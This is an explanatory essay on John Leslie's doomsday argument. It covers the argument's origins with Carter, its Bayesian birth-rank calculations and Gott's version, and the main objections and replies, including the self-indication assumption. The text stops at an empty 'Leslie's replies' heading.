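# John Leslie's doomsday argument: how he stated it and how he defended it

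## What is the doomsday argument, and how does Leslie's version work?

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. It starts from a person's birth rank, which is their place in the order of all human births, past and future. Roughly a hundred billion people were born before us. If humanity dies out within a few centuries, people alive today have fairly ordinary birth ranks, but if it lasts for millions of years or spreads across the galaxy, they belong to a tiny and very early minority. Defenders of the argument claim that this difference is evidence, and that anyone who takes their own birth rank into account should think an early end more likely than a study of wars, plagues and asteroids alone would suggest.

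The physicist Brandon Carter conceived the argument in the early 1980s. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, put it into print in 1989 and became its most prolific defender. His version compares two hypotheses. Under Doom Soon, humanity ends early and relatively few humans ever live. *Apocalypse not just now*, a review of Leslie's main book on the subject in the London Review of Books, gives the example of an end by 2150. Under Doom Deferred, humanity lasts long or spreads widely, and vastly more humans live.

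### How the argument reached Leslie

Carter was already known for the anthropic principle, a name he introduced in 1974 for a warning about biased evidence. Observers can find themselves only at times and places where observers can exist, so what they see may be a poor sample of the universe. *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) explains the point with a mousetrap. An investigator wants to know whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in a barn, sets a trap and catches a mouse. The catch is weak evidence that mice are eating the wheat, because an ordinary mousetrap would hardly ever catch a rat. Similarly, we cannot infer from life on Earth that life is common on planets like ours, because the first planet we examined was bound to have life on it.

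The 1983 paper expresses this reasoning using Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Carter used it to argue that the evolution of a scientific civilisation included at least one highly improbable step and probably no more than two. The paper contains no doomsday argument. The closest it comes is in the printed discussion at the end, where Carter remarked that a man-made ecological disaster "might well be discussed with reference to the anthropic ...", but that it had nothing directly to do with what he had presented.

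Carter kept the application mostly to lectures. In *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning*, Carter (2007) dated his first prediction of this kind to about 25 years earlier and stated it mildly, saying that we should not expect future humans to greatly outnumber those who have lived so far. Either a sudden catastrophe or a gentle, controlled fall in population would fulfil this prediction, and he thought such a fall had already begun in some developed countries.

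Leslie got the idea second-hand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 chapter *The Doomsday Argument* gives the fullest account of its origins, writes that Leslie had heard rumours of Carter's discovery from the physicist Frank Tipler. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, a later attempt to reconstruct Carter's reasoning, also says that Leslie was working "only from rumours". Tipler seems to have supplied the name as well. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, report this on Leslie's word and add that Carter objected to calling the end of human history "doom".

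Leslie first published the argument in 1989, in the bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society and in his book *Universes*. He followed these with articles in *The Philosophical Quarterly* (1990), *Mind* ("Time and the Anthropic Principle", 1992) and the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* (1994), and brought the work together in *The End of the World* in 1996. By then the physicist Holger Nielsen and the astrophysicist Richard Gott had each published a version.

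### Balls in an urn

The central calculation in Leslie's version uses Bayes's theorem to turn prior probabilities into posterior ones. The prior probability of a hypothesis is the probability one gives it before counting a particular piece of evidence, and the posterior probability is the one it has afterwards. One multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

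Leslie liked to argue from urns, and *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom 1996) gives an example with convenient numbers. Two urns look the same, but one holds ten balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holds a million numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, which is equally likely to be either one, and get number 7. The chance of drawing that number is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior probability that the left urn is the small one is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.000001), or about 99.999%.

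Bostrom stresses that the evidence from a draw depends on how much more probable the number is on one hypothesis than on the other, not on how improbable it is in itself. Every single ball is an unlikely draw from a large urn, so number 7 is no stranger than number 523,816, but drawing number 523,816 would have proved that the urn was the large one. Since some draws would rule out the small urn, a draw that fails to do so has to count in its favour. Otherwise the evidence could only ever favour the large urn.

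### From balls to births

Leslie asks us to treat birth ranks in the same way. He thought the anthropic principle also gives us reason not to consider our position more exceptional than it has to be. In *The end is nigh*, written just before his book came out, Leslie (1996) imagines a universe in which 100,000 technological civilisations of roughly equal size will arise. One of them has to be the earliest, but if everybody in all of them believed that theirs was, only about one person in 100,000 would be right.

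The standard worked example comes from *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001). Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion (Doom Soon) or 200 trillion (Doom Deferred). After looking at the known dangers, you are fairly optimistic and give Doom Soon a prior probability of 5% and Doom Deferred 95%. Your birth rank is about 60 billion.

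If the total is 200 billion, and your rank is like a ball from an urn, the chance of your having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion. If the total is 200 trillion, the chance is 1 in 200 trillion, which is a thousand times smaller. Bayes's theorem then gives:

Posterior of Doom Soon = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before taking birth rank into account, the odds on Doom Soon were 5 to 95. Birth rank multiplies the first number by a thousand, so the odds become 5,000 to 95, a probability of about 98%. This rise in probability, from 5% to 98% in the example, is the doomsday shift. Once the priors are chosen, the only step that isn't arithmetic is treating a birth rank as a random draw, which Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption.

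The figure of 60 billion is now out of date. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* puts the number of people born so far at roughly 117 billion, with 132 million more each year. The newer figure doesn't change the 98%, because a rank of 117 billion is possible on both hypotheses, and the chance of holding any one possible rank depends only on the total. It does bring Doom Soon closer. A total of 200 billion now leaves room for 83 billion more births instead of 140 billion, which at the present rate means about 630 years instead of about 1,060.

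Leslie's own figures give the same result by a slightly different method, since he usually considered the period in which a person lives rather than their exact rank. Because of the population explosion, Leslie wrote, roughly one in ten of all the humans born so far were still alive. If humanity ended soon, then, it would be quite ordinary to have lived in the 1990s. If it survived for many more centuries at its present size, perhaps only one human in 10,000 would have lived then, and if it colonised the galaxy, maybe fewer than one in ten million. One in ten is a thousand times one in 10,000, so a prior of 5% would again become 98%. Only the ratio between the two totals matters, because the number of people alive today is the same in both cases. Leslie's own estimate of the risk over the next five centuries rose much less, from 5% to about 40%.

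### Why there is no date in the argument

Two hypotheses are enough to show the mechanism, but humanity's total could be almost any number. Kopf and colleagues write out the general rule. Let *N* be the total number of humans who will ever live, P(*N*) its prior probability and *r* your birth rank. Then

P(*N* | *r*) is proportional to P(*N*) ÷ *N*, for every *N* of at least *r*,

and totals smaller than *r* get a probability of zero. In words, divide the prior probability of each possible total by that total, and rescale. A total ten times as large suffers a penalty ten times as heavy.

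The rule has nothing to work on until someone supplies the priors. In the example with 200 billion and 200 trillion, different starting points lead to very different conclusions, even though the shift multiplies the odds by a thousand each time:

| Prior probability of Doom Soon | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.01% | 9.1% |
| One in a million | 0.1% |

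Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* reports that Leslie presented the argument as a reason to revise one's probabilities. Someone who began extremely confident of a long future might remain fairly confident afterwards. Leslie also thought people could affect the outcome, since those who take the risk more seriously may do more to reduce it, and a lower risk would change the prior probability from which the argument starts.

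The result depends as much on which hypotheses we compare as on the probabilities we assign them. Suppose we add a middle possibility to the example, a total of 2 trillion, and give it a prior of 45%, with 5% for 200 billion as before and 50% for 200 trillion. The posterior for 200 billion, which would mean an end within a few centuries, is then about 52%, and nearly all the rest goes to 2 trillion. The earlier figure of 98% was so high largely because the example left out every total between 200 billion and 200 trillion.

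With a full range of totals, the result depends on how quickly the prior falls as *N* grows. Kopf and colleagues tried priors that fall as a power of *N*, up to some very large maximum. If the prior falls faster than 1/*N*², we should expect a small total even before the shift, and the birth rank adds little. If it falls more slowly than 1/*N*, the expected total stays far above the number born so far even after the shift. The doomsday argument turns an expectation of a long future into an expectation of a short one only when the prior falls at a rate between these two. For example, with a prior that falls as 1/*N*^1.5, a birth rank of 100 billion and a maximum of 100,000 trillion, the shift reduces the expected total from about 100 trillion to about 300 billion.

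The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, considers the opposite extreme, a prior on which every total from 1 to 10<sup>100</sup> is equally likely. The rule then makes a total of exactly 100 billion a thousand times more probable than a total of exactly 100 trillion. But there are so many more large totals than small ones that the chance of humanity's final total being less than ten times the number born so far is only about 1%. Nobody has good reason to hold this prior, and Schwarz adds that we know much more about our situation than our birth rank. But the case shows that the 1/*N* penalty is not alarming by itself.

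The result also depends on what exactly one is unsure of. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* supposes that species like ours have some unknown chance of ending at 200 billion members, and otherwise end at 200 trillion. It applies Bayes's theorem to the possible values of that chance, counting people across all such species. If every value is equally likely, the prior probability of an early end averages 50% and the posterior is about 86%, compared with 99.9% in the simple urn calculation. Other priors with the same average give posteriors from 66% to 97%. The paper presents this method as closer to Carter's practice than Leslie's urns are, because Carter compared general theories rather than single outcomes.

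Even a firm probability for *N* would not give a date for doomsday, because *N* counts births, not years. If the total is 200 billion, the remaining 83 billion births would take about 630 years at today's rate, but 83,000 years at a million births a year. This is why Carter could regard a slowly shrinking population as satisfying his prediction.

### Gott's version, and the 17,000 years

Richard Gott's argument, published in *Nature* in 1993, does give an interval for how long something will last. Gott assumed that if nothing is special about the moment at which one observes a thing, that moment falls at random between the thing's beginning and its end. There is then a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95% of the span. If 2.5% of the span has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and if 97.5% has passed, it is 1/39 as long. So with 95% confidence, the thing will last for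 another 1/39 to 39 times its present age.

Gott's favourite example was the Berlin Wall, which he saw in 1969, when it was eight years old. He used the middle half of the span instead of the middle 95%, which gave the wall a 50% chance of falling between 2.67 and 24 years later. Scientific American notes that it fell 20 years later. Bostrom applies the method to humanity by measuring time in births. With 60 billion past births, the 95% interval for births still to come runs from 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion.

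Gott's argument doesn't include a prior, which Bostrom considers a crucial flaw. In *The Doomsday Argument*, he gives the counterexample of someone whose terrorist group plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight. For that person, the monument's age is a poor guide to its future. We also know a good deal about humanity's prospects, so we can't estimate its future as if we knew nothing. Kopf and colleagues record Gott's later explanation that he had been adopting a specific vague prior, equivalent to one in which P(*N*) is proportional to 1/*N*. Combined with the 1/*N* rule, this prior gives a posterior proportional to 1/*N*², which leaves a 5% chance that the total exceeds 20 times the number born so far. Leslie's method therefore yields Gott's upper limits under this particular prior, and people with different priors have no special reason to accept them.

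An estimate of this kind made the news in June 2026. Bischoff (2026), in *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, started with the 117 billion people born so far and reasoned that we can be 95% certain of not being among the first 5% of all humans who will ever live. The total is then at most 20 times 117 billion, or 2.34 trillion, and at about 130 million births a year we would reach that limit in 17,100 years. Days later, The News International's *When will humans go extinct?* (2026) described the same calculation as a new study by researchers.

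Both articles trace the argument to Carter, but they use Gott's reasoning, except that the whole 5% chance of error is placed at the early end of history. If Bischoff had split it between the two ends, as Gott did, the limit would have been about 35,000 years. Neither article takes into account how likely a long future was to begin with. On Leslie's method, someone might start out 99.99% sure that there will be 200 trillion humans in total, with 200 billion as the only alternative. After taking their birth rank into account, they would still be about 91% sure of the larger total and would have no reason to accept a limit of 2.34 trillion.

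## Why reason as if one's birth rank were drawn at random?

Most of the dispute over the doomsday argument is about whether we may treat our birth ranks as if they had been drawn at random from an urn, even though no such draw took place.

Leslie's own reason for treating birth rank as random was rather loose. In 1990 he wrote that, unless we have grounds for believing otherwise, we should take our place in history to be "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, turned this idea into a definite rule, the self-sampling assumption, under which you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class who ever actually exist. Your reference class is the set of beings among whom you count yourself. Bostrom notes that Leslie never formulated the rule, although parts of Leslie's defence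 bear directly on it.

Leslie's talk of typical positions can give the wrong answer, so a definite rule is needed. The philosopher Mark Greenberg gave an example in his 1999 review of Leslie's book for the London Review of Books. An urn contains either 20 names or 40, and yours is drawn 20th. That is last among 20 but in the middle among 40, so a preference for typical positions would favour 40. But the chance of being drawn 20th is 1 in 20 if the urn holds 20 names and 1 in 40 if it holds 40, so the draw doubles the odds that it holds 20, which is also the answer the self-sampling assumption gives.

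### Cells, emeralds and batches

Bostrom's simplest example in support of the rule is a prison with a hundred cells and one person in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners all know this, but not the colour of their own cell. Most people agree that each prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue one.

If all the prisoners bet on blue, 90 of them win, whereas tossing coins would produce about 50 winners. Bostrom admits that counting winners does not settle the matter, since a list telling each prisoner by name which colour to choose could make all hundred win, but no prisoner could tell which list was right. He adds that 90% is the only probability of being in a blue cell that they could all adopt without accepting bets that are sure to lose them money as a group. At 95%, each would pay 95 cents for a ticket worth $1 if their cell is blue, and together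 they would spend $95 to collect $90. At 80%, each would sell such a ticket for 80 cents, and together they would take in $80 and pay out $90.

Leslie's stories extend this reasoning to people who live at different times. In one, he imagines an experiment in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 receive them several centuries later. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If every recipient bets on the earlier century, there will be three winners and 5,000 losers. You should therefore bet on the later one, which has a probability of 5,000 in 5,003, or about 99.94%. Since you could be in either century, it would be strange to leave the people of one of them out of your reference class.

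The emerald story still differs from our situation, because we know which century we live in. Leslie's other story is closer, because in it you start from something you know about yourself. A plan calls for rearing three humans of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. You learn that you are one of these people and that you are female, but not which sex the planners chose for the large batch. Suppose you would otherwise have thought the large batch equally likely to be female or male. The chance that a random member of the experiment is female is 5,000 in 5,003 if the large batch is female and 3 in 5,003 if it is male. The posterior probability that the large batch is female is again about 99.94%.

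Leslie told this story to answer the objection that a woman in the experiment learns nothing from being female, because her genes made her female and she would have found herself so whatever the size of the female batch. But a fact about yourself can be evidence even if you could not have been otherwise. If everyone in the experiment bets that the large batch shares their own sex, 5,000 people are right and three are wrong.

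Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver raised a similar objection to the doomsday argument in *Mind* in 1998. They pointed out that our bodies have an almost fixed place in the evolutionary order, since nobody's DNA could come before that of their ancestors. Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, accepts this but denies that it matters, because genes would at most be another way of finding out one's birth rank, much as wearing contact lenses shows that one lives after 1900. He also calculates that if people in the two-batch story refuse to infer anything from their sex, on average 2,501.5 of them win their bets and as many lose.

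These stories make a good case for reasoning across centuries and across differences between people. In both, however, the total population is fixed at 5,003, whereas in the doomsday argument it is unknown.

Cosmology provides another reason for the rule. Black holes emit particles at random, so in a large enough cosmos a few observers might come out of them, even in universes otherwise hostile to life. A theory of many universes is therefore strictly compatible with almost anything we might see. To test such a theory, we have to assume that we are probably not among these freak observers. Leslie reasoned in the same way in *Anthropic Prediction*, where he mentions the physicists' remark that a black hole might emit a television set or Charles Darwin, and says that nobody should expect to have come into existence like that. This is a good reason to want some such rule, but it doesn't show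 that the rule must cover all future humans.

### Would the first humans have been misled?

A Cro-Magnon who used the doomsday argument would have underestimated humanity's future. Bostrom accepts this in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* and replies that a good method of estimating probabilities may still mislead people in exceptional positions. If every human who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth, 90% of them will be right.

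Korb and Oliver thought the overall record was poor as well. They imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 members, each of whom predicts that the total will be no more than twice their own birth rank. Of these predictions, 501 are right and 499 are wrong, hardly better than tossing a coin. Bostrom answered that twice one's birth rank is the tightest limit on which such people would accept an even bet, so they should expect to be right only about half the time. With a limit of three times their rank, 667 of the 1,000 would be right, and with thirty times, 967 would.

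Leslie also answered the objection that somebody has to be early. In his example, a hat contains your name, and you think there is a 2% chance that it holds ten names and a 98% chance that it holds a thousand. Your name is among the first three drawn. Somebody had to be in the first three however many names there were, but the probability of ten names still rises to about 67%, because your name is far more likely to be among the first three if there are ten names than if there are a thousand.

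Greenberg objected to this counting of winners because the proportion of a population that meets with some outcome can differ from the chance facing any individual in it. Florida might have a higher annual death rate than Georgia, even though people of every age are safer in Florida, because more Floridians are old. This is a fair warning, but the example works because people know how old they are. Someone who didn't know their own age would do well to go by the overall death rate. So the proportions are a reasonable guide for people with no relevant information that sets them apart, and the critics have to show that our situation is different.

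### Could we have been born later?

Greenberg doubted that you could, in any sense, have been born at another point in history. If you couldn't, your birth rank would be the same however long humanity lasted, so it would be no evidence about humanity's future. He also argued that we are necessarily alive when we consider our place in history, so the pool we come from excludes everyone who isn't alive now.

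Bostrom thinks this last point rests on an ambiguity. You are certainly alive at whatever time you consider the question, but, like the people with the emeralds, you may not know what time that is. The self-sampling assumption only specifies how confident you should be of having a certain birth rank given a certain total number of humans, which doesn't imply that you could have been Leonardo da Vinci. The woman in the two-batch story can learn something from being female without believing that she could have been a man.

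Greenberg also had a more careful argument. Suppose an urn holds either 10 numbered balls or 100, and you draw number 3. This favours 10 only if ball 3 was certain to be in the urn on either hypothesis. If the ten balls could have been any ten of the hundred, ball 3 had a 1 in 10 chance of being in the urn and then a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn. The combined chance is 1 in 100, the same as drawing it from the full hundred, so the draw favours neither hypothesis.

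Greenberg applied this to people. If the first 100 billion humans would be the same individuals whether or not trillions more came after them, you were always going to have an early birth rank. If you could have been born anywhere among the trillions, you might never have existed under Doom Soon. Either way, he concluded, your living now is not evidence that humanity will end early.

Leslie responded that what matters is the probability of finding oneself in the twentieth century, given that one was born human at all. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, Leslie insisted that we need consider only the actual course of history, in which we definitely exist. A vast future population would make us exceptionally early even if we could not have been born later.

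Greenberg seems right that this begs the question. If nobody could have had a different birth rank, then calling it unlikely that we are so early is just another way of calling it unlikely that most humans are still to come. But Leslie could have given a better reply, that the balls in the urn stand for birth ranks instead of individual people, and the first 100 billion ranks exist on both hypotheses. This meets Greenberg's condition, provided that we may take our own birth for granted. It isn't obvious that we may if a larger humanity would have made our birth more likely.

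### No one did the sampling

William Eckhardt, a commodities trader who wrote about the argument in 1993 and 1997, denied that birth ranks are random. He asked how a random selection could give the right weight to people who have not yet been born. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober developed a similar objection in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* (2003).

Leslie considered the objection that no deity drew our souls from an urn and put them into bodies. He replied that we often reason with imaginary urns. In one example, Jim and Mike drive equally often in the same city, but Jim has had twenty accidents and Mike none. To see whether this could be bad luck, we can imagine drawing one of two balls, marked "Jim" and "Mike", twenty times. The "Jim" ball would come out every time only about once in a million attempts, so Jim is probably the worse driver. Similarly,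 if an arrow hits you on a small island, you can compare the chance that you happened to be in the wrong spot with the chance that somebody aimed at you.

Sober accepts the urn analogy in cases like these because they involve a real chance process. Drivers have a tendency to crash, and archers to aim well or badly, but he argues that nothing has a tendency to assign people their dates of birth.

Bostrom's prison example is a good answer to the demand for a physical process of random selection. The prisoners could have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe, with no lottery of any kind, and 90% would still be the right probability as long as they had no evidence about the colour of their own cell. The doomsday argument also requires only uncertainty, and Bostrom says of it, "We don't postulate a time-travelling stochastic stork!"

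Sober proposed a test of Leslie's assumption. If it is right, he argued, the date at which you join something should be correlated with the date at which it ends. Sober had joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association much later. Assuming that the two are equally old and both still exist, the numismatic association should tend to end first. Sober was confident that no such pattern holds for organisations, the cities people visit or the magazines they read. He concluded that the evidence counts against the assumption.

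But Leslie's assumption doesn't predict this pattern. Suppose two organisations are both 60 years old, and each will last either 100 years or 1,000. If your joining date is a random draw from an organisation's lifetime, the chance of joining in any particular year is 1 in 100 if it lasts 100 years and 1 in 1,000 if it lasts 1,000. Your joining date therefore favours the shorter life by ten to one, whether you joined in year 10 or year 50. Which organisation you joined first is no evidence about which will end first, so Sober's test can't count against Leslie.

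A stronger point is that "random" may mean different things. Greenberg observed that someone chosen by picking a random square foot of England would probably live in the countryside, although most English people live in towns. Similarly, picking a person from a random moment in history is different from picking a random birth rank. If one century has a billion births and the next has nine billion, a random moment is equally likely to fall in either, but a random birth has a 90% chance of falling in the second. Sober notes that Gott's assumption about times is therefore incompatible with Leslie's assumption about people unless births are spread evenly over history. We cannot choose between them just by assuming that we are not special.

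Unlike Bostrom's prisoners, who don't know the colour of their cells, we already know roughly what our birth rank is. Bostrom takes up this problem in *The Doomsday Argument*. A result we already know can still be evidence, since someone who has drawn ball number 7 can still work out how likely that draw was from each urn. To do the same with birth ranks, we would have to imagine not knowing our own rank while keeping all our other relevant evidence, and then ask what probabilities would be reasonable.

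It is hard to describe a situation in which we don't know our birth rank. Bostrom tries supposing that humanity is one of a million similar intelligent species scattered through space and time. We would not then know our rank among all observers, but we would still know that we were about the 60 billionth members of our own species. A sceptic could spread their probability evenly over our species' possible places among the others, but not over places within our species, and the doomsday shift would not follow. Bostrom calls this a loose end for people who don't already find the argument's probabilities convincing. The gap is serious, because Leslie's stories work best for people who don't know their birth rank, and we know roughly what ours is.

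### Who counts as human?

The reference class also needs a boundary. When the hypotheses imply different total numbers of observers, the answer depends on who is in the class. In the prison, where the boundary falls makes no difference. If polar bears occupy ten of the blue cells, each human should be 80/90 confident of being in a blue cell, whether or not bears count as observers, because the humans know that they are not bears.

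Leslie suggested that it may not matter much whether thinking machines count as human, because we can limit the argument to the next few centuries, when he saw little chance that people would transfer human thought processes to machines and call the machines human. Bostrom replied that many researchers expected machines to reach human-level thought within the first half of this century. If our successors belong to a different reference class, the argument would at most suggest that they will replace us before vastly more humans have lived.

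Leslie also thought that we could choose which group to count to suit our question. If we want to know how many two-armed humans there will be, we can count only those, just as we can decide which shades count as red before estimating the number of red balls in an urn. Bostrom's counterexample is a haemophiliac who expects gene therapy to eliminate the condition. Being early among all haemophiliacs who will ever live doesn't seem to be a special reason to expect that therapy to succeed.

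Narrow reference classes can also produce absurdly alarming results. If you count only people born on or after the day you were born, you are always among the first. Leslie replied that one should adjust the prior probabilities to suit the class, a suggestion he credited to Carter. The prior probability that humanity would end in the week of your birth was tiny, so even a large increase would leave it small.

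Bostrom considers this a vain hope. He asks us to compare the class of all humans with the class of humans who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA, assuming that both will die out together. In his example, you give a 25% prior probability to extinction before 2100. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 billion humans will have lived if that happens, 10 billion of whom knew of the discovery. If it doesn't, there will be 200 billion more humans, all of whom know of it.

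| Reference class | Total if the end comes before 2100 | Total if it comes later | Posterior probability of an end before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 200 billion | 400 billion | 40% |
| Humans who know about DNA | 10 billion | 210 billion | 87.5% |

Leslie's adjustment can make the two results agree. If humanity ends at the earlier date, 5% of all humans know about DNA, compared with 52.5% if it ends at the later one. Someone who first counts their own knowledge of DNA as evidence would cut the 25% probability of the earlier end to about 3%, and using the narrower class would then raise it to 40%. But this calculation treats "all humans" as the proper class from the start. If someone prefers a different starting class, adjusting the priors won't show that they are wrong.

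### The groups of 95 and five

In *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, Leslie (1997) came to think that this kind of reasoning has a stranger consequence. In his example, a hundred women are divided at random into a group of 95 and a group of five. A coin toss then decides which group is called "Heads" and which "Tails". An outside observer should think it 50% likely that the Heads group is the larger. But Leslie argued that each woman should be 95% confident that her own group is the larger, whether or not she has heard its name, while recognising that the women in the other group have equally good reasons to think the same of theirs.

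Leslie concluded that justified probabilities can differ between observers for reasons other than some of them knowing truths that others don't. He accepted that this seemed paradoxical and used it to answer a new objection to the doomsday argument, the objection he considered most interesting so far.

*Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?* (Bostrom 1999) judged the reasoning fallacious. Suppose one of the women, Liz, is in the Heads group but doesn't know that it is the Heads group. She should be 95% confident that "the group I am in" is the larger, but only 50% confident that "the Heads group" is. Both descriptions refer to the same group, but she doesn't know that, just as someone might not know that the morning star is the evening star. So far she and the outside observer agree about the Heads group.

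If Liz learns that she is in the Heads group, her probability that it is the larger group rises to 95%, but she now has information that the observer lacks. If the observer learns it too, their conclusion should depend on how they came to hear about Liz. If they picked her at random from all hundred women, they should also say 95%. If they picked her from the larger group, they should say 100%, and so should Liz once she knows how they picked her. Liz and the observer no longer disagree once they share their evidence.

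Bostrom adds that anyone who insisted on a real difference could lose money by it. For example, a woman who doesn't know her group's name but is 95% confident that the Heads group is larger should gladly pay $72.50 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is. Over many repetitions, the Heads group will be larger about half the time, so she will lose $22.50 per ticket on average.

People who follow the self-sampling assumption can still disagree in less puzzling ways. In Bostrom's example, a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails, and a bookie exists either way. The bookie should give heads a probability of 2/13, or about 15%, because being the bookie is less surprising when only one other person exists. The people created by the toss should give it 20/31, or about 65%. They disagree because each knows something different about who they are. In a wide range of such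 cases, Bostrom found no bet that both sides would expect to profit from.

A sceptic could have used Leslie's paradox as a reason to reject the self-sampling assumption, and the doomsday argument with it. Bostrom therefore suggested that his refutation of Leslie might give the doomsday argument some new, indirect support.

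## Does the fact of being born at all cancel the argument?

Leslie's stories about emeralds and batches keep the total population fixed, but Doom Soon and Doom Deferred differ in how many people ever live. If a larger total population made your birth more likely, then the fact that you were born is evidence for Doom Deferred, and you should count it along with your birth rank.

The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks raised this objection in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 1992. Bostrom later named the principle behind it the self-indication assumption. It holds that your own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. In *Preprint archive*, an annotated bibliography, Bostrom credits Dieks with the idea but notes that the original paper did not show that this effect exactly cancels the doomsday argument's shift in probability. Kopf and colleagues,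 who had arrived at the objection independently, supplied the calculation in 1994.

### The exact cancellation

Let P₀(*N*) be the probability that *N* humans will ever live, judged without assuming that you are one of them. Counting your existence as evidence multiplies this by *N*:

P(*N*) is proportional to *N* × P₀(*N*).

Your birth rank *r* then divides the result by *N*, as in Leslie's calculation:

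P(*N* | *r*) is proportional to P(*N*) ÷ *N*, and so to P₀(*N*), for every *N* of at least *r*.

You end up with the probabilities you started with, except that totals smaller than your own birth rank are now impossible.

In the earlier example of 200 billion or 200 trillion humans, the odds on Doom Soon start at 5 to 95. Doom Deferred has a thousand times as many people, so learning that you exist changes the odds to 5 to 95,000, a probability of about 0.005%. Learning your birth rank then favours Doom Soon by a factor of a thousand, which changes the odds to 5,000 to 95,000 and returns the probability to 5%.

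Bostrom warns against taking only one of these steps, which he compares to stopping halfway across a road. Someone who counts their existence but ignores their birth rank will be absurdly optimistic. The cancellation also does not remove ordinary dangers. Kopf and colleagues thought human history could well end rather soon for reasons such as disease, pollution and weapons.

They claimed only that nobody who starts from P₀(*N*) needs the doomsday argument, not that they had proved it wrong. They explained the difference with two roads, one with 10 houses and the other with 1,000. If you pick a house at random from all 1,010, it is 99% likely to be on the long road. Learning that it is the seventh from the north end makes the odds even, because each road has exactly one seventh house. If you instead toss a coin to choose a road and then pick a house on it at random, the odds start even, and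 getting the seventh house favours the short road by 100 to one. Leslie's calculation follows the second procedure.

A great deal therefore depends on what our ordinary estimates of the risk already include. Someone who studies asteroids and plagues and arrives at 5% has not asked how likely they were to be born, which suggests the 5% belongs to P₀(*N*). Dieks (2001) called the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective", because it relates prior probabilities to posterior ones without determining either. Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, added that our ordinary judgements already reflect our place in history, since we apply scientific estimates to our own future knowing that we live now. On this view, the 5% is already a posterior probability, and the corresponding prior is 0.005%. Bostrom replies that the self-indication assumption leads to such a prior, and calls Dieks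 a closet supporter of it.

### Ten people or a thousand

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) reduces the dispute to a single coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into the other rooms. You know all this, and then find that your room number is 10 or lower.

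| | Probability of heads before you see your room number | Probability after you find it is ten or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 50% | 99% |
| Olum | 1% | 50% |

The physicist Olum compares two experiments with volunteers from a large pool. In the first, the experimenter tosses the coin and picks volunteers at random, ten for heads or a thousand for tails. Being picked is then strong evidence of tails, and Olum's figures are right. In the second, the experimenter always includes you and picks only the rest at random. Being included is then no evidence of how the coin landed, and Leslie's figures are right.

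Olum thinks creation resembles the random selection. The other experiment guarantees you a place however the coin lands, and at most nine other people could share that guarantee, so if the coin lands tails, most of the thousand cannot reason as you do. To follow Leslie, you would have to believe that God was bound to create you however the coin fell. This is a good argument against treating our existence as guaranteed. But random selection requires a pool of people to pick from, and no such pool exists before anybody is created.

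Another of Olum's arguments doesn't rely on the pool. Suppose a coin toss produces ten billion people if it lands tails and fewer if it lands heads. On Leslie's view, the initial probability of heads is 50% whether heads would produce a billion people or one, but zero if heads would produce nobody. On Olum's view, this probability falls smoothly towards zero as the number of people heads would produce shrinks.

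Leslie's answer also changes if God tosses the coin many times. Many batches of both sizes then exist, and Leslie agreed that most people should expect to be in a large one. People in the first ten rooms of their batch should therefore think heads and tails about equally likely. He defended the 99% figure only for a single toss or a few tosses.

His reason was that after a single toss, only one of the two groups exists. The other consists of merely possible people, and nobody can find themselves to be merely possible. Betting on this view loses money over many repetitions. Suppose people in the first ten rooms pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. They win about half the time and lose an average of 40 cents per ticket. Leslie accepted this, and wrote that in such cases we should not estimate probabilities by asking which bets would win most over endless repetitions.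 He had argued for the emerald bets by counting winners, but in that case all the winners and losers exist. His position is consistent, but it gives up a common test of probabilities in the cases where his critics want to apply it.

Bostrom thinks Leslie drew this line in the wrong place. In his view, the result depends on how many people exist regardless of the toss. Suppose there are already a thousand people, and a coin toss adds either one or ten. If you learn that you are one of those added, the toss is about ten times as likely to have added ten people as one, because the new people make up 10 in 1,010 of the population if ten were added and 1 in 1,001 if one was.

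For humanity, the people who exist regardless would be intelligent aliens. Bostrom notes that the more of them there are, the closer the two effects come to cancelling, and that they cancel exactly if there are infinitely many. The doomsday argument can therefore fail even for someone who rejects the self-indication assumption. Olum finds it very strange that humanity's prospects should depend on whether there are civilisations too far away to affect us.

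### Leslie's replies

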